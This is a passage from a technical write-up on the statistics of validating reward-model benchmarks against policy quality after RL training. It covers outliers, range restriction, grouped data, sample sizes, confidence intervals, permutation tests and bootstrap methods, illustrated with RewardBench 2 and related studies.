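| 6 | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| 7 | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 58.9 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
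| 8 | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| 9 | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| 10 | Tulu SFT | Tulu, flipped | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| 11 | Tulu SFT | Tulu, flipped | 22.1 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| 12 | Tulu SFT | Tulu, flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| 13 | Llama Instruct | Skywork + Tulu | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| 14 | Llama Instruct | Skywork + Tulu | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| 15 | Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
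| 16 | Tulu SFT | Skywork | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| 17 | Tulu SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

A second listing in the paper gives benchmark scores that differ from these by up to 0.6 points. The correlations below use the scores in the table.

| Reward models included | Number | Pearson, benchmark vs PPO | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.72 | −0.04 |
| All except model 12 | 16 | 0.21 | −0.25 |
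| On-policy (1–12) | 12 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| On-policy, unflipped labels (1–9) | 9 | −0.26 | −0.33 |
| Other base model or data (13–17) | 5 | −0.94 | −1.00 |
| All with unflipped labels (1–9, 13–17) | 14 | −0.72 | −0.72 |

A team that used the benchmark to choose from these 17 reward models would pick model 13, whose policy scores 54.5. The untrained starting policy scores 54.1 and the best of the 17 policies scores 60.7, so the team would gain 0.4 points out of a possible 6.6. Picking at random would give a score of 57.1 on average. Only two of the reward models trained on flipped labels produce worse policies than model 13. A study that reported only the first Pearson coefficient would not show any of this and would seem to have validated the benchmark.

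The same choice, model 13, gives the best result for best-of-16. Across the 17 reward models, benchmark score and best-of-16 result correlate at 0.91, and still at 0.87 without model 12. The abstract describes RewardBench 2 as "highly correlated with downstream performance", which is accurate for best-of-n. For PPO, Malik and colleagues say more cautiously in the main text that the benchmark gives a rough signal among low-scoring reward models, and that teams should consider their own training setup rather than just take the top scorer.

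### One extreme reward model

Most of the pooled correlation of 0.72 comes from model 12. Its benchmark score is 50.5 points below the mean and its PPO score is 19.1 points below, so it accounts for 86% of the numerator in Pearson's formula (966 of 1,118).

Statisticians call the potential of a point to pull a fitted line towards itself its leverage. With n points and x̄ the mean of the metric,

h_k = 1/n + (x_k − x̄)² / Σ(x_j − x̄)²

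The leverages in a sample add to 2, so the average here is 2/17, or 0.12. Model 12 has a leverage of 1/17 + 2,550/5,256 = 0.54. Leverage depends only on the metric, so a team can compute it before training any policies and see that one training run will dominate the result.

Model 12 also adds very little information, because it is almost exactly model 4 with its preferences reversed. Reversing every preference turns an accuracy of 70% on pairs into 30%, so the two models' accuracies should add up to about 100%. Models 4 and 12 score 78.8% and 21.9% on the original RewardBench, 66.9% and 33.1% on RM-Bench (another benchmark of pairs), and 63.5% and 36.2% on PPE's human preference pairs. The sum is within a point of 100% each time. The run with model 12 therefore only confirms the expected result that a policy gets worse when it is rewarded for bad answers.

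Model 12's PPO score depends on whether the starting policy counts as a checkpoint. The score of 38.0 is supposed to come from the best checkpoint, but the starting policy scores 54.1, so it evidently wasn't counted. A team that noticed the drop would keep the starting policy. If model 12 is given 54.1 instead and everything else stays the same, the correlation over all 17 reward models falls from 0.72 to 0.44.

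Spearman's coefficient limits the influence of such a point, because the worst reward model is only one rank below the next worst, however far behind it is. A large gap between the two coefficients, such as 0.72 against −0.04, is a sign that a few points may be responsible for the result.

Removing one point at a time can fail to show that a correlation depends on a few extreme points when several of them lie in the same direction. Among the twelve on-policy reward models, Pearson's r is 0.88 with or without model 12, because model 11 is extreme in the same direction. Without both, r falls to 0.65, and without model 10 as well, it is −0.26. The positive correlation depends entirely on these three models, which are the ones with flipped labels.

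### The same problem in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation have dealt with this for longer. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition for translation systems and validates automatic metrics against human ratings of the entries, typically 10 to 15 systems per language pair. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) reanalysed the 2019 results and found that a few very bad systems made metrics look much better than they were.

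Mathur and colleagues' clearest case is English to German translation, with 22 systems, two of them outliers. BLEU, a widely used metric that counts overlapping word sequences, had a correlation with human ratings of 0.97 with all systems and 0.81 without the outliers. For YiSi-2, which compares the translation directly with the source text, the correlation fell from 0.92 to −0.01. YiSi-2 gave a terrible system a low score, but its scores had no relation to quality among the other 20. When Mathur and colleagues drew random samples of ten systems, every metric they examined had a correlation above 0.97 as long as the sample included the worst system.

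Small samples of similar systems were just as misleading. In German-to-English translation, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for those ranked first to fourth, although the two groups differed by only one system. Mathur and colleagues found the same instability in small groups of similarly ranked systems at all levels of quality, whereas an earlier analysis had concluded that metrics fail on high-quality systems.

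They recommend removing outliers with a rule that the outliers themselves can't distort much. With s for the human ratings of the systems:

1. Compute MAD = 1.483 × median(|s − median(s)|), a measure of spread.
2. Compute z = (s − median(s)) / MAD for each system.
3. Remove systems whose z is above 2.5 or below −2.5.

The rule identifies outliers from the human ratings alone, because a system that looks unusual only relative to its metric score may be one the metric scored wrongly. The rule can still remove evidence against a metric. In English-to-Russian translation, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to a bad system, and removing that system raised YiSi-2's correlation with the human ratings from −0.77 to 0.13. Mathur and colleagues therefore warn against reporting only the correlation calculated after removing outliers.

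The PPO scores have a median of 59.5, and the median distance from it is 1.0, so MAD is 1.483 and the rule removes any reward model whose policy is more than 3.7 points from the median. This removes models 11, 12 and 13 and leaves a correlation of −0.15. Removing model 12 makes sense because no team would consider using it. But model 13 has the highest benchmark score and one of the worst policies, so removing it hides the benchmark's most important error. A study should exclude only reward models outside the population of interest, and it should report the result with and without them.

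### Too narrow a range

A sample can also be too uniform. Suppose the outcome rises with the metric along a straight line, with equal scatter everywhere. If a study then includes only reward models from part of the metric's range, the line and the scatter stay the same but the metric varies less, so it accounts for a smaller share of the variation in the outcome. With r for the correlation over the full range and u for the standard deviation of the metric in the sample divided by that in the full range, the correlation in the sample is

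r_sample = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

A correlation of 0.75 across the full range of reward models is expected to fall to 0.35 in a sample a third as spread out. *R-Align* may be such a case. On one of its three benchmarks, the reward models' accuracies lie between about 73% and 76% and correlate with policy performance at 0.37. *R-Align* presents this as a failure of accuracy to discriminate between reward models. That is true for a team whose candidates all fall within those three points, but the result is not evidence that accuracy would fail to separate a reward model at 65% from one at 75%.

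Selecting reward models by their scores on the metric under test restricts the metric's range in the same way. This may have contributed to the negative correlation PPE found between RewardBench scores and policy quality, which Frick and colleagues attribute to reward models having improved since RewardBench appeared. Range restriction weakens a correlation but can't reverse its sign, so it doesn't fully explain their result. With nine reward models in a narrow range, however, chance can easily make a weakened correlation negative.

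The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate the correlation over a wider range, but this is risky because it assumes that the linear relationship continues where the study has no data. It is usually better to decide which range matters. A team choosing between candidates that score 60 to 70 needs the correlation within that range, even if it is low, because a higher correlation from a wider sample would overstate how well the metric predicts policy quality among those candidates.

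### When the outcome stops improving

Range restriction can't account for the drop in correlation from 0.88 to −0.26 among the on-policy reward models. The standard deviation of the benchmark score is 19.2 for all twelve and 5.9 for the nine with correct labels, so u is 0.31 and the formula predicts a correlation of about 0.5 for the nine. Chance may explain part of the difference, but the straight-line assumption also seems wrong, because the benchmark score rises from 49.8 to 68.5 between model 9 and model 1 while the PPO scores stay between 59.5 and 60.7.

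Malik and colleagues conclude that PPO performance saturates, meaning that any reasonably good reward model produces about the same policy. The policies' scores are also close to the 60.3 of a Tulu model trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data. The remaining variation looks largely like noise. Reward models 4 and 7 have the same base model, training data, learning rate and number of epochs, yet their policies differ by 0.8 points, two thirds of the spread among all nine.

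Adding stronger reward models would widen the metric's range but wouldn't help if their policies also ended up at 60. The study would need an outcome on which good policies still differ, such as scores on a harder test or after a longer training run. Gehrmann notes a related problem with evaluation metrics, that biases in the evaluation become more noticeable as systems improve and become harder to tell apart.

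Malik and colleagues avoided saturation in their best-of-16 experiment by using a fairly weak model to write the responses. They had also tried three stronger models, but these answered so many questions correctly that it mattered little which of the 16 responses a reward model picked. So the correlation of 0.87 applies to a generator that often makes mistakes. A team with a better generator should expect a smaller benefit from choosing the right reward model, and probably a lower correlation.

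Whether an outcome is saturated can also depend on the subject. *Nemotron-Cascade* compared reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters under a single training recipe. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, was around 3% higher with the largest reward model than with the smallest, while results on code differed by less than 1%. The code results could therefore hardly validate any metric. A pilot can detect this early by training policies on the weakest and the strongest plausible reward model and checking that their outcomes differ by more than those of two runs on the same reward model.

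### Pooling groups that differ

The five reward models with a different base or different data score higher on the benchmark than the nine good on-policy ones (69.4 against 60.6 on average), but they produce worse policies (56.4 against 60.1). Malik and colleagues attribute the worse policies to the mismatch between the reward model and the policy or its training prompts.

Group differences like these can reverse a correlation. Among the ten on-policy reward models that score above 40 on the benchmark, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO score is 0.65. Adding the five mismatched models changes it to −0.31. The extreme form of this effect is Simpson's paradox, in which every group shows one trend and the pooled data show the opposite.

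Subtracting each group's mean metric and mean outcome from its members' values removes the differences between groups before the correlation is computed. Among the 14 reward models with correct labels, the pooled correlation is −0.72. Subtracting separate means for the nine on-policy models, the three based on Llama Instruct and the two trained only on Skywork data leaves −0.24, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample this small. The strong negative correlation therefore came mostly from differences between the groups, and it does not show that a higher benchmark score makes a reward model worse.

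The −0.94 correlation among the five mismatched reward models has the same weakness, because this subgroup also mixes two kinds of model. The three based on Llama Instruct average 71.4 on the benchmark and 55.6 after PPO, while the two trained on Skywork data average 66.5 and 57.8. The differences between the two groups' averages account for 78% of the numerator in Pearson's formula. The five models do rank in exactly the opposite order on the two measures, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times.

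Subtracting group means isn't always right, however. If a team is choosing between a Llama-based and a Tulu-based reward model, the metric also needs to predict the difference between the groups, which the subtraction removes. A study should therefore report both the pooled result, which includes differences between groups, and the within-group result, which excludes them.

### Relatives count for less

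Seventeen reward models built from one pretrained model provide less evidence than 17 built from different ones, because reward models that share a pretrained model tend to make the same mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) shows this in an unusually controlled experiment. The researchers pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then trained five reward models from each copy, again varying only the seed, for a total of 25 for each of three tasks at each of three model sizes.

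The 25 reward models in each set had almost the same accuracy, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points, but they diverged when used to select or train policies. Two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time on both tasks where this was measured. Reward models from the same run gave one another's top-ranked responses higher scores than models from other runs did. A plain accuracy benchmark can't explain differences between such reward models, since they all score about the same. The random seed of the pretraining run mattered more than the seed of the later fine-tuning, so 25 reward models from five runs are in some respects closer to five independent cases than to 25.

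Malik and colleagues found a weaker similarity within families of their own reward models. They compared how the reward models ranked eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Each family ranked its own base model's responses higher than the other families did, and reward models trained on Tulu data ranked Tulu's responses higher than those trained on Skywork data did.

A formula from survey statistics, which Leslie Kish published in 1965, gives a rough idea of the loss. If k measurements have errors with an average pairwise correlation of ρ, then averaging them is only as precise as averaging

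n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied this to nine language models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The nine came from seven model families but were worth only about two independent judges, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.44. Nor does buying from different companies guarantee independence: *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites evidence from more than 350 language models that their errors are substantially dependent across providers and architectures.

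As *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out, Kish's formula describes the averaging of standardized errors. A validation study estimates a correlation, where the loss also depends on how the metric varies. For families of m reward models each, the variance of an estimated slope grows by a factor of roughly

1 + (m − 1)·ρ_x·ρ_e

where ρ_x measures how similar family members are on the metric, and ρ_e how similar they are in the part of the outcome that the metric doesn't explain. Take twelve reward models in three families of four, with both values at 0.8. The factor is 1 + 3 × 0.64 = 2.92, so the twelve are worth about four independent ones. If each family instead covers the whole range of the metric, ρ_x is close to zero and little is lost.

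It is therefore better to include both weak and strong reward models from every family than to have one family of weak models and another of strong ones. But this makes the result more precise only for families like those in the study. Three families still provide little evidence of what will happen with a fourth.

### Deliberate damage and natural variation

Flipping labels is a convenient way to produce reward models of different quality. Wen and colleagues made all ten of theirs this way, and the three weakest reward models in the RewardBench 2 experiment were also made this way. The base model, prompts and training recipe can stay fixed, so any difference in the policies must come from the labels or chance. If the policies don't get worse as the share of flipped labels rises, something is wrong with the pipeline or the outcome measure.

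But such a series is an easy test for a metric, because randomly flipped labels do similar damage to all kinds of comparisons, and almost any set of test pairs will reveal it. Real reward models also have systematic faults. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, reward models for factual accuracy led to summaries that were too short, those for summary quality led to summaries that were too wordy, and those for helpfulness led to formulaic answers. Reward models for the same task tended to share the same fault. A harder controlled test would be to build one such fault into a series of reward models at increasing strength, for example by adding more and more training pairs in which the longer answer wins, and check whether the metric falls along with the policy's quality.

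Natural variation comes from the choices developers make, such as the base model, the dataset, the size and the learning rate. Only a sample with this kind of variation can show whether the metric helps with choosing between real candidates, but several things usually change at once. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, larger reward models led to better chat results. A metric that only tracked size would have predicted those results well, even though it added no information beyond the parameter count.

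Downloading public reward models is the easiest way to get natural variation, but their developers may have tuned them to the benchmark being tested. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new RewardBench agreed less for public reward models than for those they trained themselves, and they suspect that developers had optimized for the old version. A benchmark can therefore predict policy quality poorly for public reward models and still be useful to a team that doesn't tune its models to it.

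### A sampling plan

Before choosing reward models, a team should write down which decision the metric will support. The sample should consist of reward models trained from a single base model if the team will use the metric to compare training recipes for that model, but it should cover the lineages on a public leaderboard if the team will use the metric to pick a reward model from there. The table lays out a sample for this broader case and gives the number of reward models the RewardBench 2 experiment had in each group.

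| Group | What to vary within it | In RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's lineage, data matched to its prompts | Recipes from barely usable to best available | 9 |
| Policy's lineage, other data | The same recipes | 2 |
| Other lineage, matched data | The same recipes | 3 |
| Other lineage, other data | The same recipes | 0 |
| Deliberately damaged controls | Type and strength of the damage | 3 |

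The groups should be about the same size, and the metric should cover a similar range in each. A team can train or download many more reward models than it needs, score them all, and then choose which ones get a PPO run. The chosen models' scores should be spread evenly over the range in which the team expects to make decisions. The damaged controls belong in a separate group so that the main correlation can't be due to them.

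The main result should be the correlation within each group, shown with a scatter plot that labels every reward model. To show how much is lost by choosing by the metric, it should be reported alongside the scores of the policy trained on the metric's top-ranked reward model, the policy trained on the best reward model, the average trained policy and the untrained policy. For the nine good on-policy reward models in RewardBench 2, these scores are 59.8, 60.7, 60.1 and 54.1. Choosing by the benchmark gives a policy 0.9 points below the best and slightly worse than a random pick would give on average, but it keeps 5.7 of the 6.6 points gained by training on the best reward model.

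The last check is to recompute the pooled correlation with parts of the sample left out. Leaving out one reward model at a time gives between 0.71 and 0.77 for 16 of the 17, and 0.21 for model 12. Leaving out whole families is more revealing:

| Family left out | Reward models left | Pearson, benchmark vs PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 0.72 |
| Tulu base, Skywork + Tulu data (1–3) | 14 | 0.69 |
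| Tulu base, Tulu data (4–9) | 11 | 0.78 |
| Tulu base, flipped labels (10–12) | 14 | −0.72 |
| Llama Instruct base (13–15) | 14 | 0.85 |
| Tulu base, Skywork data (16–17) | 15 | 0.72 |

The team should group reward models into families by the base model and preference data they share, and should do so before it sees the outcomes. If leaving out one family reverses the sign of the pooled coefficient, as it does here, the study should not present that coefficient as evidence for the metric.

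## How many reward models are needed?

Published validation studies have mostly trained policies on between 6 and 17 reward models. With 17, researchers can usually show that a strong correlation isn't zero, but they can't distinguish it from a moderate one.

### The margin of error around one correlation

A second sample of K reward models from the same population would give a different correlation. The error is lopsided, because a correlation can't exceed 1: if the true value is 0.9, a sample can miss it by far more on the low side than on the high side. The statistician Ronald Fisher dealt with this by stretching the scale near 1 and −1:

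z = atanh(r) = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

If metric and outcome are jointly normally distributed, the error in z is roughly normal too, with a standard error of 1/√(K − 3) whatever the true correlation. A 95% interval then takes three steps:

1. Convert r to z.
2. Add and subtract 1.96/√(K − 3).
3. Convert both limits back with r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1).

Frick and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.77 for PPE's nine reward models. The value of z is 1.020 and its standard error is 1/√6 = 0.408, so the margin is 0.800. The limits on the z scale are 0.220 and 1.820, which convert back to correlations of 0.22 and 0.95. Squaring these, the metric might account for anywhere from 5% to 90% of the variance in policy quality. The interval is also not adjusted for the many metrics that Frick and colleagues compared.

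| K | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.68 to 0.96 | −0.28 to 0.99 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 9 | −0.25 to 0.87 | 0.29 to 0.96 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| 17 | 0.03 to 0.79 | 0.52 to 0.92 | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| 30 | 0.17 to 0.73 | 0.62 to 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 | 0.72 to 0.86 | 0.85 to 0.93 |

High correlations have narrower confidence intervals, so a study needs fewer reward models if the metric predicts policy quality well than if it predicts it only moderately well. However, researchers don't know in advance how well the metric predicts policy quality.

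### Detecting a correlation

The least demanding goal is to show that metric and outcome are related at all. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, two-sided, if the true correlation is ρ. On Fisher's scale this requires

K = 3 + [(1.96 + 0.84)/atanh(ρ)]²

Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 takes about 29 reward models, while 0.7 takes about 14 and 0.8 about 10. *Table of sample sizes required for tests*, from MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, quotes a simpler rule for Pearson's r, that 8/r² observations give at least 80% power. By this rule, the same three correlations require 32, 17 and 13 reward models.

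Studies smaller than this miss real correlations and exaggerate the ones they detect. With nine reward models and a true correlation of 0.5, the chance of a significant result is only about 27%. The sample correlation must reach about 0.67 to be significant, so every significant positive result overstates the true correlation. If researchers publish only significant results, readers of nine-model studies will think the metric's correlation is 0.7 or 0.8 when it is actually 0.5.

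A counterexample requires far fewer reward models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies on successive checkpoints of one 4-billion-parameter reward model, a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The most accurate checkpoint did not produce the strongest policy. Unless that difference is training noise, it disproves the claim that the most accurate reward model always produces the best policy. But it doesn't show how often the most accurate reward model fails to do so, which is what a team choosing a reward model needs to know.

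### Measuring a correlation

A team that wants to know how much to rely on a metric needs a narrow interval, and that takes many more reward models. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, give standard errors on the z scale for all three coefficients, writing r for whichever one the study uses:

- Pearson: 1/√(K − 3)
- Spearman: √[(1 + r²/2)/(K − 3)]
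- Kendall: √[0.437/(K − 4)]

To find K, the team picks a full width w for the interval and guesses the correlation. A first approximation is

K₀ = 4c²(1 − r²)²(1.96/w)² + b

where c² is the numerator under the root (1 for Pearson) and b is the number subtracted from K. For a Pearson correlation of 0.7 and a width of 0.3, this gives 4 × 0.260 × 42.7 + 3 = 47.4, so 48 after rounding up. The second step corrects the approximation. The actual Fisher interval at K₀ = 48 has a width of w₀ = 0.302, slightly too wide, and

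K = (K₀ − b)(w₀/w)² + b

gives 48.5, so the study needs 49 reward models. The table lists the numbers for a width of 0.3 at other correlations.

| Expected coefficient | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99 | 111 | 46 |
| 0.7 | 49 | 60 | 24 |
| 0.8 | 28 | 35 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 16 | 8 |

A confidence interval with a width of 0.3 is not very precise, since the correlation could be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.82. Getting a width of 0.2 around a Pearson correlation of 0.7 takes 105 reward models, and a width of 0.1 takes 404.

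The table lists smaller numbers of reward models for Kendall's τ than for Pearson's r, but entries in the same row are not comparable, because τ is usually smaller than r for the same data. For normally distributed variables, τ = (2/π) arcsin(r), so a Pearson correlation of 0.7 corresponds to a τ of about 0.49. Kendall's τ therefore requires close to 46 reward models in this case, almost the same as the 49 for Pearson's r.

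If the team overestimates the correlation when planning, the interval will be wider than intended. For example, if it plans for 0.7, trains 49 policies and then finds a correlation of 0.5, its interval runs from 0.25 to 0.68, which is nearly 50% wider than planned. One solution is to keep adding observations until the interval is narrow enough, as *Sequential Accuracy in Parameter Estimation for Population Correlation Coefficients* proposes. The team should then set the target width beforehand and stop only when the interval reaches it, however good the correlation looks before then.

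Ranking several metrics by how well they predict policy quality usually takes even more reward models, because the metrics' correlations with policy quality tend to differ only slightly.

### Sample sizes in published studies

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the larger validation studies. Its benchmark, CARB, tests whether reward models can pick the culturally appropriate response out of four, in ten languages. The study used 20 reward models for best-of-16 and 17 to train policies with GRPO, starting from the same Tulu model that RewardBench 2 used. The last column of the table shows the 95% Fisher interval for each study if it had observed a Pearson correlation of 0.7, so the intervals differ only because of sample size.

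| Study | Method | K | Interval around 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Best-of-16 and PPO | 6 | −0.26 to 0.96 |
| Frick and colleagues (PPE) | DPO | 9 | 0.07 to 0.93 |
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-1,280 and PPO | 10 | 0.13 to 0.92 |
| Zhang and colleagues (CARB) | GRPO | 17 | 0.33 to 0.88 |
| Malik and colleagues (RewardBench 2) | PPO | 17 | 0.33 to 0.88 |
| Zhang and colleagues (CARB) | Best-of-16 | 20 | 0.37 to 0.87 |
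| Malik and colleagues (RewardBench 2) | Best-of-16 | 113 | 0.59 to 0.78 |

Only the best-of-16 experiment with 113 reward models estimates a correlation nearly as precisely as most readers would expect of a published result. None of the studies that trained policies used at least 29 reward models, the number needed to detect a true correlation of 0.5 reliably. The entry for Wen and colleagues is based on their ten reward models rather than the 90 overlapping pairs formed from those models.

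The CARB result shows that 17 reward models can be enough to detect a strong correlation. Zhang and colleagues report an r² above 0.6, which means a correlation of at least 0.77. At 0.77, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.91, well above zero. For M-RewardBench, a translated version of RewardBench, they found an r² below 0.1, and the correlation was not statistically significant. This doesn't show that M-RewardBench is useless, because a correlation of 0.3 in 17 reward models is compatible with anything from −0.21 to 0.68. With so few models, any correlation below about 0.48 would not have been statistically significant.

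The same caution applies to *R-Align*, where reward model accuracy on three benchmarks correlated with policy performance at 0.366, 0.382 and 0.220. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.366 from zero would take about 30 reward models. With fewer, a respectable correlation of 0.6 would also be hard to rule out.

### Where the formulas fail

All of these numbers are optimistic for samples as small as those in validation studies. Bonett and Wright repeat a recommendation to use Fisher's interval for Pearson's r only with at least 25 observations. They also cite work in which the interval for Kendall's τ did reasonably well with more than 10. They tested their own formula for Spearman's ρ in simulations with samples of 20 or more. Most studies that train policies have fewer observations than these limits.

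Skewed data cause the most trouble, because Fisher's formula assumes that both variables are normal. Bonett and Wright note that heavy tails can seriously change how much Pearson's r varies between samples when the true correlation isn't zero. In RewardBench 2, the correlation across 17 PPO runs is 0.72, with a 95% Fisher interval of 0.37 to 0.89. Removing model 12, which had flipped labels, lowers the correlation to 0.21, a value the interval shouldn't exclude. Rank coefficients avoid the problem of heavy tails because their formulas hold for any data that become normal after a monotonic transformation, such as taking logarithms.

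The formulas for the Spearman and Kendall rank coefficients assume there are no ties. Ties arise when a benchmark has few prompts or when outcomes are rounded, as with the two PPE policies that share an Arena Score of 1173. A study with many ties should report more decimal places if it has them, or use a version of the coefficient that corrects for ties.

Similarity among the reward models adds the most uncertainty, because the standard error has K − 3 in its denominator. Twelve reward models with a correlation of 0.8 give an interval of 0.42 to 0.94. If they come from three families and are equivalent to only about four independent models, the standard error triples and the interval widens to about −0.70 to almost 1. This calculation is rough, but no plausible refinement would make the result precise.

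### Exact permutation tests

A permutation test doesn't require normally distributed data or a large sample. If the metric is unrelated to the outcome, every way of matching the K metric scores with the K outcomes is equally likely. The test computes the correlation for every possible matching, and the p-value is the share of these correlations that are at least as far from zero as the observed one.

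With four reward models, there are 24 ways to match the metric's ranking to the ranking of policy quality. One gives a Spearman correlation of 1 and another gives −1, so even a perfect correlation has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 8.3%. A study with four reward models therefore can't reach significance at the 5% level. With five, only a perfect correlation is significant, with a p-value of 2/120, or 1.7%. A correlation of 0.90 has a p-value of 10/120, or 8.3%. With six, the correlation has to reach 0.89 to be significant.

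*Personalized RewardBench* tests six reward models and concludes that accuracy on its benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. It reports a Spearman correlation between accuracy and policy quality of 0.257 for best-of-16 and 0.371 for PPO. Six accuracy ranks can be matched with six quality ranks in 720 ways, of which 179 give a correlation of 0.371 or more and another 179 give −0.371 or less. Random scores would therefore produce a correlation at least as strong as the PPO result, in either direction, about half the time (two-sided p = 0.50). For best-of-16, the p-value is 0.66.

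The raw scores weaken the case further. InternLM2-1.8B has by far the lowest accuracy of the six, 54% on average, but the policy trained on it with PPO comes second, almost level with the best. Pearson's r, which takes into account how far that accuracy is below the others, is −0.34. Two standard coefficients therefore have opposite signs on this sample, so it doesn't support a conclusion in either direction.

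*Personalized RewardBench* supports its rankings with 95% intervals for each reward model's accuracy. The intervals extend only about three percentage points on either side because each is based on 767 to 1,074 response pairs. They are correct, but they measure only the uncertainty in the accuracy of these six reward models. They don't show whether six other reward models would have the same relation between accuracy and policy quality.

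When K is too large to list every matching, a few thousand random matchings are enough. With 17 reward models, there are already more than 350 trillion possible matchings.

A permutation test can give a small p-value even when the correlation depends on one reward model. In the RewardBench 2 data, a random matching has a 1 in 17 chance of pairing the lowest benchmark score with the lowest PPO score. About a fifth of the matchings that pair them reach a Pearson correlation of 0.72, and almost none of the others do. The p-value is therefore roughly 1/17 × 1/5, or 0.01, which is significant even though the result depends on model 12. It is more useful to run the test on the sample without the damaged controls.

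### Three kinds of bootstrap

Permutation tests give a p-value but no confidence interval. To get an interval without assuming normality, researchers use the bootstrap, which treats the sample as a stand-in for the population. They draw a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, and compute the correlation on it. After repeating this a few thousand times, they take the middle 95% of the correlations as the interval.

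A validation study can resample two things, reward models and prompts. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) works out the consequences of this choice for automatic summarization metrics, where the units are summarization systems and input documents. The corresponding options for reward models are as follows.

| What the bootstrap redraws | What the interval covers |
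|---|---|
| Prompts | The same reward models and policies, tested on new prompts |
| Reward models, each with its policy | New reward models from the same population, tested on the same prompts |
| Both | New reward models tested on new prompts |

A team that wants to apply a metric to its next reward model needs the last or at least the second. Unlike summarization studies, reward model studies usually use separate prompts for the benchmark and the policy evaluation, so the bootstrap has to resample each set of prompts separately.

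Deutsch and colleagues tested the methods on three collections of human-rated summaries. They randomly split the systems and the documents into halves, computed a 95% interval for the Pearson correlation on one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. They repeated this 1,000 times for each method. The table shows how often the interval contained the other half's correlation at the system level.

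| Method | TAC'08 (58 systems) | SummEval (16) | REALSumm (25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's formula | 72% | 87% | 85% |
| Bootstrap over systems | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Bootstrap over inputs | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Bootstrap over both | 82% | 98% | 94% |

They took 95% as the target and recommended redrawing both systems and inputs. That target is probably too high. A 95% interval should contain the true correlation 95% of the time, but the other half of the data supplies only a second noisy estimate of it. If both estimates are equally noisy and roughly normal, the interval should contain the second one about 83% of the time. By that standard, the bootstrap over both is somewhat too cautious on the two smaller collections, and Fisher's formula and the bootstrap over systems do better than the 95% target suggests. The bootstrap over inputs falls short of both targets, so an interval that redraws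 only prompts overstates how precisely the correlation is known.

Deutsch and colleagues resampled both systems and inputs and found wide confidence intervals for metrics that researchers had relied on for years. ROUGE-2, for example, scores a summary by the word pairs it shares with a summary written by a person. On SummEval, with 16 systems and 100 documents, the 95% interval for its Kendall correlation with human ratings was −0.09 to 0.84. This means ROUGE-2 might put as few as a tenth of the pairs of systems in the wrong order, or slightly more than half. On TAC'08, with 58 systems, the interval was 0.49 to 0.74. The largest studies that trained policies used about as many reward models as SummEval has systems.

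### More prompts don't replace more reward models

Adding prompts to a benchmark takes less work than training more policies, so researchers with a small K may want to compensate with a larger benchmark. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, measured how much this helps. They computed the automatic scores on all 11,490 documents in the test set, whereas earlier work had used only the 100 whose summaries people had rated. The human ratings stayed the same, and the variance of the automatic scores fell by about 99%.

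| Bootstrap | Narrower on SummEval by | Narrower on REALSumm by |
|---|---|---|
| Over inputs | 51% | 16% |
| Over systems | 1% | 6% |
| Over both | 14% | 12% |

A hundredfold increase in documents therefore barely reduced the uncertainty from having few systems. A reward model study should still use the whole benchmark, since scoring takes little compute.

The same paper shows that even a well-estimated correlation over all pairs of systems may be of little use for comparing similar ones. Researchers typically claimed progress when a system improved by about half a ROUGE point. For pairs that differed by no more than that on ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, Deutsch and colleagues found a Kendall correlation with human ratings of 0.08 on SummEval and 0.0 on REALSumm, compared with 0.45 and 0.73 over all pairs. Most of the overall agreement came from pairs so far apart that any reasonable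 metric would have ordered them correctly.

They warn that few pairs are this close, so the estimates are uncertain. SummEval's 16 systems form 120 pairs, and only about a fifth of them were within half a point of each other. A validation study with 17 reward models has 136 pairs. If a fifth of them are close enough to resemble a real choice between candidates, the evidence about that choice comes from only 27 pairs, which share the same few policies. Adding very good and very bad reward models raises K but adds few close pairs.

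### Bootstrapping a small sample of reward models

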